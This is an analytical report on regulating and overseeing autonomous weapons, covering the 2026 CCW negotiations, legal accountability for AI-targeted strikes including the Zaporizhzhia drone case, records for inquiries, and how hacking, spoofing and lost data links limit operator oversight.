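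The ban on unpredictable weapons requires human understanding, because the ICRC's 2021 position described them as weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Predictability therefore depends on the person and the surroundings as well as the machine. Even if a network always gives the same score to the same picture, its operator can't predict the attack without knowing which pictures the camera will capture and how the network tends to score them. A narrow target area can reduce how much the operator needs to know. If an area contains only enemy tanks, a commander can anticipate the result fairly well without knowing much about the classifier.

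The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) defends both the ban on targeting people and the limit on types of target. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which forces could use these weapons against people without a significant risk of breaking the law. The people at risk include civilians and soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. The ICRC adds that police might adopt such weapons, and that armed groups and criminals might acquire or modify them. Its proposed ban would cover any weapon triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, and any weapon whose target profile represents people. The ban would have outlawed the reported Ukrainian test near Bakhmut, where the drones' targets included soldiers.

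The ICRC would let the remaining autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become legitimate targets only because of how someone uses them. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops temporarily but returns to civilian use before the strike. Fuel tanks are a similar case, and this limit would probably have ruled them out as targets for the Russian drone that reportedly killed civilians in Zaporizhzhia.

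The standards differ most in what they ask of people before launch:

| | Before launch | During the attack | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| British policy | Set the weapon's limits and understand the system appropriately | Supervise in real time where the context requires it | Clear human responsibility for outcomes |
| NATO principles | Test the system and define its uses | Be able to disengage or deactivate it if it behaves in unintended ways | Clear human responsibility, with traceable systems |
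| Political Declaration | Review legality, test the system and train personnel in its limits | Be able to detect unintended consequences and deactivate the system | Auditable methods and documentation |
| Meaningful human control (Article 36) | Know the intended outcome, the technology and the place | Be able to intervene in time | Someone accountable for the attack |
| ICRC | Avoid human targets and limit the type of target, area, duration and scale | Supervise, intervene and deactivate in time | Existing duties under the law of war |

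The ICRC's limits would also be the easiest to check after an attack. An investigator can find out from a mission file whether the crew set a time limit, but would find it much harder to judge whether the crew's understanding was appropriate.

### China, Russia and Israel

China has supported a ban on some autonomous weapons, but has defined them very narrowly. In a 2022 working paper, it listed five features of an unacceptable weapon: it is lethal, acts without human intervention throughout its task, is impossible to stop, has indiscriminate effects, and learns in ways that take it beyond what people expected. The Harpy doesn't learn or attack indiscriminately, so the ban would not cover it. Few armed forces would want a weapon with all five features, so China would give up very little.

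China has been more accommodating than Russia on the treaty process itself. It supported the "continuous development of rules" at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

Russia told the same meeting that human control is an important way to comply with the law of war, but that states should decide its "specific forms and methods". This would in effect let each government judge its own control. Russia also sees no convincing reason for new restrictions and argues that autonomous weapons can reduce harm. The United States, too, regards existing law as the basis for regulating these weapons, but it has at least published a domestic procedure that outsiders can compare with its conduct.

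Israel also opposes legally binding rules, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). In earlier statements, Israel argued that people exercise judgement throughout the design, testing, approval and use of a weapon, which then operates as people programmed it. That description fits a Harpy, which people program with a list of frequencies, better than a weapon with a trained classifier, which learns its rule from data.

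### The expert group's 2026 report

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) discuss autonomous weapons mainly in a group of governmental experts. In 2019 they adopted eleven guiding principles. One is that people must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because accountability can't be transferred to a machine. Another allows human-machine interaction to take different forms at different stages of a weapon's life. Neither principle specifies what a person must know or be able to do during an attack.

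The group's latest mandate, from 2024 to 2026, was to agree on "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group spent 30 days in formal meetings on a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. It adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The last session overran, and the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement the next day, according to the AFP report *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* in The Express Tribune (2026).

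The report first describes the weapons it covers. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained on the last evening that coverage depends on what a system can do, not on its main purpose. A drone such as the Altius would therefore appear to be covered even when its orders require an operator to make the final decision. The American directive gives more weight to how a crew uses a weapon.

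The chair also had to explain that "specific group of targets" means, as in the directive, targets that people have identified, not a category from which the weapon selects its own. On this point, the 128 parties ended up close to the American definition.

The report's central requirement is "control and human judgment" to ensure that people use the weapons lawfully. The earlier draft in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, had "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In the new wording, "human" describes only the judgement, which could leave the control to a machine. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

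Earlier drafts were firmer about this requirement. A November 2024 version would have prohibited systems that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By December 2025, the wording was that such judgement and control is "needed" and that states "should" ensure it through a list of measures. Turkey, which joined the consensus in September, stated for the record that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control.

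The December draft contained five measures for exercising judgement and control:

- a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations
- limits on the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, so that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects
- no significant change to the mission by the weapon itself without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission
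- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or neutralises itself
- a defined perimeter, and use only against military objects

The second measure resembles the ICRC's limits on area, duration and scale. The fourth would permit a drone that cuts its communications, as long as it can disable itself. So the drones near Bakhmut might have met several of these conditions if they operated in a small enough area and had a self-destruct timer.

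Before the final session, the draft lost its rule limiting the weapons to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC noted in August that the July draft lacked this rule and had no ban on targeting people, and it asked states to add both. The chair mentioned neither rule when he explained his last revisions in September or when he presented the finished report. Turkey stated on the last evening how it understood the measure on changes to the mission, so that measure did survive in some form.

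The wording on operators' understanding also became weaker. Under the December draft, states should ensure that a weapon's capabilities, limitations and likely effects "are understood", by testing it and training its operators and their chain of command. On 3 September the chair changed "are understood" to "can be understood" in the corresponding provision because, he said, understanding is difficult to ensure, according to the transcript in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

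Although it is difficult to prove what an operator understands, a state could satisfy the new wording with a weapon that its engineers understand, even if the person launching it doesn't. The December draft would have partly addressed this problem with separate provisions for understandable interfaces and for training in the limits of the autonomous functions.

States also argued about how predictable and explainable a weapon must be. The July draft required a weapon's functions for identifying, selecting and attacking targets to be adequately predictable and reliable, and it also mentioned traceability and explainability. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation warned during the final week that these words have separate technical meanings, and it wanted a weapon to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. That test is sensible, but it lets whoever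 approves the weapon decide how much explanation is necessary. The same delegation asked the chair to restore the word "realistic" in a provision on simulations, because realistic tests give people confidence in a system. On 3 September the chair kept the disputed terms on predictability and explanation and added text to clarify what they required.

He deleted another paragraph, which would have told states to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that nobody can use lawfully. Some delegations objected to "shall" because it is treaty language, while the chair thought that "should" might weaken existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but accepted the text as a basis for further work.

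In den Bosch called the outcome "a monumental result", but Austria complained to the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Both descriptions are fair. States that had disagreed for more than a decade now share a description of the weapons and a list of measures. However, they reached agreement partly by removing the rules that would have restricted particular weapons or targets.

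### The Review Conference of November 2026

In their report, the experts recommended that the Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 November, endorse the agreed elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. The main question was whether to start negotiating a binding treaty.

Support for negotiations had been growing. By August more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the CCW, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). On 22 October a group of 50 states led by Ireland called for a strict negotiating mandate. The group proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by that year's annual meeting, according to the Guardian, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Britain did not join the group. During the conference Stop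 Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, Jurist reported. The number of firm supporters was probably smaller, because the count included states that were only open to negotiations.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push at the conference for states to negotiate a treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which also summarises the Guardian. Another proposal, to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, attracted a clear majority, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

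The positions of some European governments were less clear. France and Germany had signed the Irish-led call in October, but the Guardian later listed them among the countries that resisted a new law and preferred a non-binding agreement. They may have supported negotiations while hoping for a modest result.

Under the CCW's consensus rule, any one of the 128 parties can block a decision. Russia used this power from the start. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that a dispute over the rights of observers disrupted the opening day, and that Russia repeatedly raised objections and proposed minor amendments on the last scheduled day. Russia argued that existing law already governs autonomous weapons.

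The United States also opposed a commitment to binding rules and favoured voluntary norms, but diplomats told the Guardian that its delegates were looking for a statement everyone could accept. It said that President Trump and President Xi Jinping had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons that same week. A government can support human control of these weapons and still oppose a treaty that defines it.

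Magnus Løvold has published the most detailed account of the last night. He works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and some of what he reports is hearsay from closed meetings. According to Løvold, supporters of a treaty first gave up the word "protocol", which would have implied binding law, and then accepted an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". The text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" at about two in the morning. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both had been removed by half past three.

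The conference ended on 21 November with states agreeing to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draft it, and states will decide only after the drafting whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

The United Nations has used the word "elaborate" in mandates that led to binding conventions, so the word alone doesn't rule out a binding treaty. The loss of any commitment on the legal form or on prohibitions is more serious. The new mandate still goes a little further than the old one, under which the group could only "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument (United Nations, 2025). The Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome "a significant step forward" (quoted in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*), but Switzerland had chaired the conference and had an interest in presenting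 it as a success. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, was more guarded and spoke of a glass "half full or half empty", according to an Associated Press report in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

The experts could use the next two years to restore the limits and the wording on understanding that they lost in 2026, but Russia or the United States could block any of these changes. Some campaigners therefore want supporters to negotiate outside the CCW, as other states did for the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on both treaties, told the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. Such a treaty could contain a clear rule on human control because no opponent could veto it, but it would bind only the states that joined, probably not the United States,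 Russia or Israel.

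## Whether human oversight keeps someone accountable

Governments that disagree about a treaty mostly share one argument for human oversight, that it keeps someone accountable. The argument is that a named person authorises each use of an autonomous weapon and so answers for what it does. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), American delegates in Geneva have made a broad version of this argument, in which accountability stays with commanders, operators and the people who design or approve a weapon.

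An armed force can easily identify who approved an attack by keeping the launch order. Whether that person is then held accountable depends largely on what they knew. Their signature shows that they approved the launch, but not that they expected what the weapon did next. It also doesn't show whether they spent twenty seconds or an hour reviewing the attack.

### Four kinds of accountability

A court can convict the people who carried out or ordered an attack. It can also convict a commander for failing to prevent or punish the crimes of subordinates, which lawyers call command responsibility. A state can owe reparations for what its forces did, and an armed force can investigate and discipline its own members. Each kind of accountability has its own standard for what someone must have known.

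**Criminal guilt** has the strictest test. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, a person is guilty only if they act with "intent and knowledge", unless the treaty provides otherwise. A person intends an act if they mean to do it, and intends a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

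The word "will" matters for a weapon that sometimes misidentifies objects. Suppose a commander knows that a drone's classifier mistakes a tractor for a military truck once in every 50 encounters. If the drone meets one tractor, the chance of a wrongful attack is 2%, and the commander can truthfully deny expecting one. If a hundred drones each meet one tractor, and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A prosecutor could argue that a commander who ordered all hundred launches knew a wrongful attack would happen, and a defence lawyer would reply that no single launch was likely to cause one.

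A person who foresees a possible harm, accepts it and carries on is reckless. European criminal law calls this *dolus eventualis*, a concept that overlaps with recklessness but is not identical to it. A commentary from the Case Matrix Network concludes that Article 30 of the Rome Statute covers neither recklessness nor gross negligence, but the Court's judges have not always agreed. Badar, in *Some Reflections on Article 30 of the Rome Statute*, recounts that a pre-trial chamber read *dolus eventualis* into the article in the Lubanga case in January 2007, but declined to rely on it in the Katanga case in September 2008. A different chamber rejected it in the Bemba case in 2009. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia was more willing to convict people for reckless killing, so the outcome could depend on which court heard the case.

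Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excuses the accused if it means they lacked the required intent or knowledge. The mistake doesn't have to be reasonable. An operator who sincerely believed a weapon would attack only tanks would have a defence, even if the manual contradicted that belief.

Command responsibility has a lower threshold. Under Article 28, military commanders are criminally responsible for crimes by their forces if they knew or "should have known" about them and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent them or have them investigated. A civilian superior must have known about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

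But Article 28 applies to crimes committed by people. A drone cannot commit a crime, and if the crew who launched it lacked intent, they may not have committed one either. A careless commander could then escape conviction because there was no crime by a subordinate to prevent.

State responsibility generally doesn't depend on what any particular soldier was thinking. A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces if that conduct breaches one of the state's obligations, and the Rome Statute doesn't change this. For autonomous weapons, the most useful obligation is probably the duty to take precautions, in Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and call off the attack if the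 target turns out not to be military.

A commander who launched a drone without asking how often it mislabels tractors may have breached the duty to take precautions while intending no harm. The state would then be responsible, but failing to take them is not in itself a war crime under the Rome Statute.

Armed forces can discipline their members for negligence. In American military law, dereliction of duty includes neglecting duties that a person should have known about. After an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, US Central Command announced disciplinary or administrative action against 16 service members. It concluded that the strike was not a war crime because it was unintentional. An inquiry can also find the cause of an accident without blaming anyone, which may do more to prevent the next one.

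An operator's ignorance therefore weakens a criminal case more than any other kind. Suppose a drone kills a farmer after labelling his tractor as a truck, and the officer who launched it did not know that it made such errors. The officer's ignorance is close to a complete defence against a charge of attacking civilians. It helps the officer's commander less, because a commander can also be judged on what they should have found out, although the case may still fail if the officer committed no crime. It hardly helps the state, which chose the weapon and trained the officer. In a disciplinary hearing, it may even count against the officer, for instance if they skipped the training. The criminal test also gives officers a reason not to learn too much about a weapon's errors.

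### The responsibility gap and the replies to it

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a war crime committed by a truly autonomous weapon. He considered three candidates. The programmers may have warned their customers that the machine would sometimes attack the wrong target, and they cannot foresee every choice of a machine that learns from experience. The commanding officer sends the machine into battle but does not choose its targets. The machine cannot suffer, so punishing it would be meaningless. Because Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

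The argument is weak for a Harpy and stronger for a weapon with a trained classifier, because nobody wrote the classifier's rule. Even with such a weapon, a commander who has seen the results of a thousand test flights may know how often a drone fails without knowing why. It seems fair to blame that commander for sending the drone somewhere a failure would kill people.

Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, holds that whoever deploys the weapon is accountable for it. In Castellanos-Jankiewicz's summary of this position, the operators' responsibility includes assessing precautions. Even when the weapon chooses the target, a person has decided to launch it. Others can judge that decision even if the person could not predict what the weapon would do, just as they can judge a gunner's decision to fire at coordinates without checking them.

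This answers Sparrow's moral argument well in most cases, but it is weaker in criminal law. The gunner and the commander did wrong by taking a risk, and Article 30, as usually read, does not cover risk-taking. Castellanos-Jankiewicz objects that criminal law ties intent to a specific attack, so a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted if the weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody can observe it. He would instead place enforceable obligations on states and make the weapons' manufacturers liable.

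Kevin Jon Heller, another legal scholar, accepts that autonomous weapons create a gap but points out that human soldiers do too. A soldier who attacks a vehicle because he mistakes it for an enemy tank commits no war crime. Heller thinks the new gap matters only if it is larger than the existing one, and he expects autonomous weapons to misidentify fewer targets than soldiers do.

Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, replies that nobody can make this comparison cleanly. Statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, and an accuracy rate measured on one sample of data may not hold in a new place. Human and machine errors are also linked, because people label the training pictures and software then influences which targets an officer considers. Bo cites the idea of a "forced error", in which a person makes the final mistake but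 earlier faults in the system made it inevitable.

Bo therefore wants courts to examine the whole system of people and machines instead of accepting the gap as a fact of war. She expects the law to shift from punishing people who carry out attacks towards punishing those who fail to supervise, and to focus less on intent and more on whether the accused could foresee and understand the risk. Courts could then hold the reckless commander responsible. But her prediction was untested when she wrote, because no one had been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an AI-enabled targeting system. She also warns that a court may be unable to establish what caused a death if the AI involved is a black box.

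Heller is right that a court that acquits honest soldiers should not convict equally honest operators. However, a soldier can tell the court what he saw and why he fired, whereas a court examining a drone's choice depends on whatever data somebody stored.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to work out what kind of control would close the gap. They started from "guidance control", an idea from the philosophy of free will. Roughly, people are responsible for what they do if their actions come from their own ability to recognise and respond to reasons. They applied this idea to machines and arrived at two conditions.

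Tracking requires the system to respond to the moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. For example, a school bus stopping beside a tank is a reason to hold fire. A drone that would still dive at the tank fails this condition unless someone is watching and can stop it.

Tracing requires that someone understood the system. *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me*, a study of physicians' attitudes to decision software, quotes the requirement that a system's actions be traceable to "a proper moral understanding" on the part of someone who designs or interacts with it. That person must be able to understand what the system can do and to accept that others may justly blame them for its effects.

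Naming someone on a launch order does not satisfy the tracing condition if that person had no idea how the weapon behaves. But the condition doesn't require every operator to understand the weapon, because a designer's understanding can be enough. This causes difficulty in war, where different people may each know only part of what matters. An engineer may know that a classifier confuses tractors with trucks, while the crew know that farmers are harvesting in the target area. Only someone who knew both facts could foresee that the weapon might kill a farmer. An armed force could reduce this problem by giving crews a list of known errors and requiring them to check it against conditions in the target area before each launch.

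### Blame that falls on the operator

Sparrow feared that nobody could fairly take the blame, whereas Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, worries that the nearest operator will be blamed even when the fault lies in the design. She calls this operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In a passage quoted by Bo, Elish describes how automated systems in aviation took over more and more of the flying while responsibility "remained focused on the figure of the pilot".

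Something similar happened after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had been looking at a phone and bore some blame, but federal investigators also criticised Uber's safety procedures and found that the car's software had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian.

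Both worries could come true after a single attack. A court might acquit everyone for lack of intent, while the military disciplines an operator for failing to press a stop button in time. Senior officers may find it easier to blame that operator than to admit an expensive weapon has a design fault. Bo expects a shift towards punishing failures of supervision, which could make this worse if operators have a duty to supervise but no realistic chance of doing it well.

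### The drone strike in Zaporizhzhia

On the morning of 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Emergency services reported two dead and nine injured that day, according to a Ukrainian news report by Halyna Shpodareva (2026). The death toll later rose to three: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

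*The New York Times* reported on 24 August that the drone had been choosing its own final target. According to summaries of the report in Meduza's *NYT* (2026) and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators directed the drone to a particular petrol station, and it could use stored images of the terrain to stay on course. On the final approach, its computer was meant to pick out a target it had learned to recognise, reportedly propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a building and exploded nearby, without reaching the tanks.

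It is less clear who set the target type. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks. Meduza writes that the operators chose the station, but attributes the choice of tanks to the drone's earlier training. Both accounts could be true if the operators selected "propane tank" from a list of categories the developers had prepared. Without such a list, the developers alone decided what type of object the drone would attack.

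There is fairly good evidence that nobody was steering the drones. They had cameras but no antennas to communicate with an operator, and the one that killed the three civilians flew in a group of about six, none of them transmitting. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small commercial computers that cost a few hundred dollars, and Nvidia confirmed the model from photographs. Ukrainian officials said the module in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so experts could read which types of target it was trained to attack. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, also reported that the recognition code was readable.

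But nearly all this evidence comes from one side in the war. The newspaper's reporters photographed the modules in two other drones, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article.

If these accounts are right, a wrong label may have had nothing to do with the deaths, because failing to clear a building is a navigation error. An investigator could learn why the classifier produced each score and still not know why the drone exploded where it did.

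Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the deaths, since the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". A prosecutor might not have to answer that question, because intentionally directing an attack at a civilian object is a war crime whether or not anyone dies. A petrol station is normally a civilian object unless, for example, it supplies army vehicles. If this station was civilian and the crew knew it, they committed the crime by sending the drone there, and it matters little that the drone was to choose among the station's tanks.

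If the station was a military target, the case would be much harder, because the prosecutor would have to prove that the accused knew the attack would cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the military advantage. The location and time would help the prosecutor, since anyone who sends explosives to the propane tanks of a city petrol station in the morning has reason to expect people nearby.

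The crew and whoever gave them the order are the obvious suspects. Commanders further up might also be liable, because they had probably had time by July to learn how the drones behaved. Ukraine says Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. The International Criminal Court has already pursued senior people over long-range strikes. In 2024 it issued arrest warrants for four Russian commanders and officials over missile attacks on Ukraine's power grid.

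The developers would be harder to convict. Article 25 of the Rome Statute covers people who provide the means for a crime, but only if they do so "for the purpose of facilitating" it. It also covers people who intentionally contribute to a group's crime knowing what the group intends. Engineers who trained a drone to find propane tanks, knowing that the army meant to send it to civilian petrol stations, might be guilty under the second provision. Nvidia almost certainly would not be guilty under either. It denies selling the modules in Russia and says it cannot track resold devices.

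Russia as a state could be responsible for the deaths without proof of what any of these people knew about the drone's software. The International Criminal Court can try crimes committed in Ukraine even though Russia is not a member, but it tries only individuals, so it would need names. If a drone sends no signals, investigators have no transmission to trace back to a crew, and Russia holds any launch order. A named person may well have authorised this strike, but for now that person probably answers only to their own superiors.

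### What records an inquiry would need

In an opinion article for Help Net Security, *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), Matthew Rosenquist calls for international agreements that include authority for investigations after an incident. Investigators would also need something to investigate. The US Senate committee's draft would require records of the data and logic behind target selection, but an inquiry into what people knew would need more than that:

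| Record | What it could help to establish |
|---|---|
| Launch order with the time, area, target types and names of those who approved it | Who chose the target and what they intended |
| Intelligence available at launch, with its date | Whether the crew verified the target and could foresee civilians there |
| Test results, lists of known errors and training records | What the crew knew and what their commander should have known |
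| Exact software version, weights and threshold, with the names of those who set them | Whether the developers or the crew made the relevant choice |
| Flight log with positions, camera pictures, labels and scores | Whether recognition or navigation failed |
| State of the radio link and any attempt to stop the attack | Whether an operator had a real chance to intervene |
| Reports of earlier failures and who received them | Whether commanders ignored a warning |

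Engineers could use the stored weights and pictures to rerun the classifier and check which score led to the attack. That would show what the weapon did, but not what its operator expected. In a criminal case, records from before the launch may therefore matter more than the flight log.

The records must also connect the software to a person. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current technical protocols can show that an AI agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. The paper proposes registering each AI system to one or more identified legal persons. For a weapon, a register could name the officer who accepted each version of the software, so that an inquiry could extend beyond the officer who launched the weapon.

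A loitering munition usually destroys its flight log when it explodes. A drone with a working link could transmit the log before impact, while one without a link would need a recorder strong enough to survive the explosion. Both options add cost, and a transmission could reveal the drone's position. It would be much cheaper to keep copies on the ground of everything loaded before launch, along with the orders, intelligence and test results. This would preserve most of what the table lists.

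Armed forces also have a good reason to encrypt onboard records, because an enemy can learn from captured drones. Ukrainian experts could read the module from Zaporizhzhia because nobody had encrypted it, and Russia may not repeat that mistake. Outside investigators need an armed force's cooperation to read its encrypted logs. As a partial solution, an independent body could hold a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. The armed force could then keep its records secret until an inquiry began but could not alter them without detection, although it could still refuse to hand them over.

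## Whether human oversight protects against tampering and lost communications

Encryption can stop an enemy from reading the software of a captured drone, but an enemy may also try to interfere with weapons still in use. Supporters of human oversight see the operator as a defence against such interference. In April 2026 the neuroscientist Uri Maoz, who doubts that operators can know what goal an AI weapon is pursuing, listed a lower risk of hacking among the benefits that Pentagon guidance claims for human oversight.

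### Anti-tamper rules in Directive 3000.09

In its 2023 directive, the Department of Defense relies mainly on engineering to prevent hacking and does not explicitly claim that human oversight protects against tampering and lost communications. Designers must give a weapon anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity appropriate to the harm that could follow if "unauthorized parties" interfered with it. Anti-tamper mechanisms make a weapon's parts and software harder to open, copy or alter, which matters most once an enemy has captured the weapon. Cybersecurity keeps intruders out of its software and networks.

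The armed services must also run repeated cyber tests on each weapon. Any AI in it must withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing, which imitates a genuine signal. Once the weapon is in use, officials must watch for changes that could make it easier to interfere with, and order more tests if necessary.

Operators contribute to this protection indirectly. The paragraph that requires anti-tamper mechanisms also requires appropriate controls and interfaces for people, and the services must train operators to understand how enemy action could affect the weapon. The glossary supports Maoz's summary most clearly. It lists cyberattacks, jamming, spoofing and infiltration of the supply chain as possible causes of a "failure", and it defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operator can end an engagement, including after a failure. The operator of a supervised weapon should therefore be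 able to stop it after a cyberattack. No similar safeguard applies to a weapon like the Harpy, which nobody supervises after launch.

The 2012 version referred more directly to losing a weapon to an enemy. It required weapons robust enough to minimise failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Department for deleting those words. A Pentagon official told campaigners that the Department had removed them for technical accuracy, and because people had asked how "control" differed from "judgment".

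The deletion probably matters little for hacking, because the new text still refers to interference by unauthorised parties, which covers more than taking control. For example, an enemy who fools a drone's camera interferes with the drone without controlling it. A less noticeable change to the requirement for testing and training may matter more. Under the 2012 text, they had to "ensure" that weapons were robust, but now they only have to "provide sufficient confidence" of it. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive, called this a softer requirement in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*.

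Developers may not follow every rule. In October 2026 a congressional watchdog reported that the Pentagon's AI projects, including weapons, don't always closely follow the Department's own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects it surveyed included weapons that recognise targets. The guidelines cover much more than security, so the finding doesn't prove that any weapon lacks protection against tampering, but it is a reason to want a second safeguard.

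### How an operator could stop a hacked weapon

A person can provide a second safeguard because someone who hacks a weapon hasn't necessarily deceived its operator. Suppose an intruder alters a drone's software so that it labels ambulances as military trucks. If the drone has to wait for approval, the operator can look at the picture, see an ambulance and refuse. An operator might also notice a drone turning back towards its own side and shut it down.

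Human oversight protects better against tampering and lost communications when a weapon needs an operator's approval to attack (a human "in the loop") than when it attacks unless the operator vetoes it (a human "on the loop"). With a veto system, the weapon will still attack if the operator looks away at the wrong moment. Requiring approval does not help against an intruder who wants to stop the weapon from firing, and an intruder who learned to send the shutdown command could disable a whole fleet.

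The best-known case of a person catching a machine's error in time involved a fault rather than a hack. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the alarm was false, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the alarm.

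Petrov had advantages that a drone operator may lack. The warning looked odd, he had several minutes to think about it, and the Soviet Union had ground radars that could confirm or contradict the satellites. He could also pass on his judgement by telephone. Similarly, an operator trying to stop a hacked weapon needs a visible symptom, enough time, an independent source of information and a working link.

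A competent intruder would try to avoid visible signs of tampering. Anyone would notice a drone flying in circles, but an attack on the building next to the target might look like an ordinary mistake.

Air defence crews have the least time, perhaps only seconds. Targeting software could put other operators under similar pressure. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate its results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

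An independent source of information matters because an intruder may have altered what the operator sees. If the video, the map and the target label all come from the hacked drone, they may agree with one another and all be wrong. Outdated data reportedly had a similar effect before the American strike on a girls' school in Iran. A second drone or a soldier watching from a hill could give the operator a separate view.

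An operator needs all four of these conditions at once. If each held in 80% of attacks, and they were independent, all four would hold in only about 41% (0.8⁴). In practice they are not independent, since jamming, for example, can cut off the operator's view of the situation and the means of stopping the weapon at the same moment.

Gallego (2026) warned in his letter to the Secretary of Defense that foreign adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause an incident, and that an ally might respond by restricting American access to its bases or airspace. An operator who recognised the interference after the first strike could prevent a second, but a single wrongful strike might already have done the diplomatic damage.

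### The data link

People who supervise a weapon from a distance need a data link, usually a radio connection that carries pictures to them and commands to the weapon. An enemy can jam the link by transmitting enough noise to drown out the signal, or can impersonate the operator and send false commands. Cryptography is a good defence against impersonation, because the weapon can reject any command that lacks a valid code showing who sent it. It cannot defeat jamming, which can stop even valid commands from arriving.

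In December 2011 Iran obtained an American RQ-170 surveillance drone almost intact. An Iranian engineer claimed that Iran had cut the drone's communications and then misled its satellite navigation so that it landed in Iran. American officials blamed a malfunction. By the Iranian account, the drone's operators had already lost contact when the deception began, so they could not stop it.

A weapon without a data link has no link for an enemy to jam or impersonate, but nobody can recall it if, for example, a bus stops beside the target a minute after launch. An enemy can still interfere with the weapon by placing a decoy in front of its camera or transmitting false navigation signals, and somebody may have altered its software before launch.

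A fibre-optic cable can avoid part of this trade-off. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones that trail a cable carrying pictures and commands as light, which radio jamming doesn't affect. But the cable's weight and length limit the drone's range, and the cable can snag or break.

| Connection to the operator | What the operator can do after launch or activation | How the connection can fail |
|---|---|---|
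| Crew beside the weapon | Watch it and switch it off by hand | An attack or fault disables the local controls |
| Radio link | Watch, approve or stop an attack | Jamming, impersonation, distance or terrain |
| Fibre-optic cable | Watch, approve or stop an attack | The cable snags, breaks or runs out |
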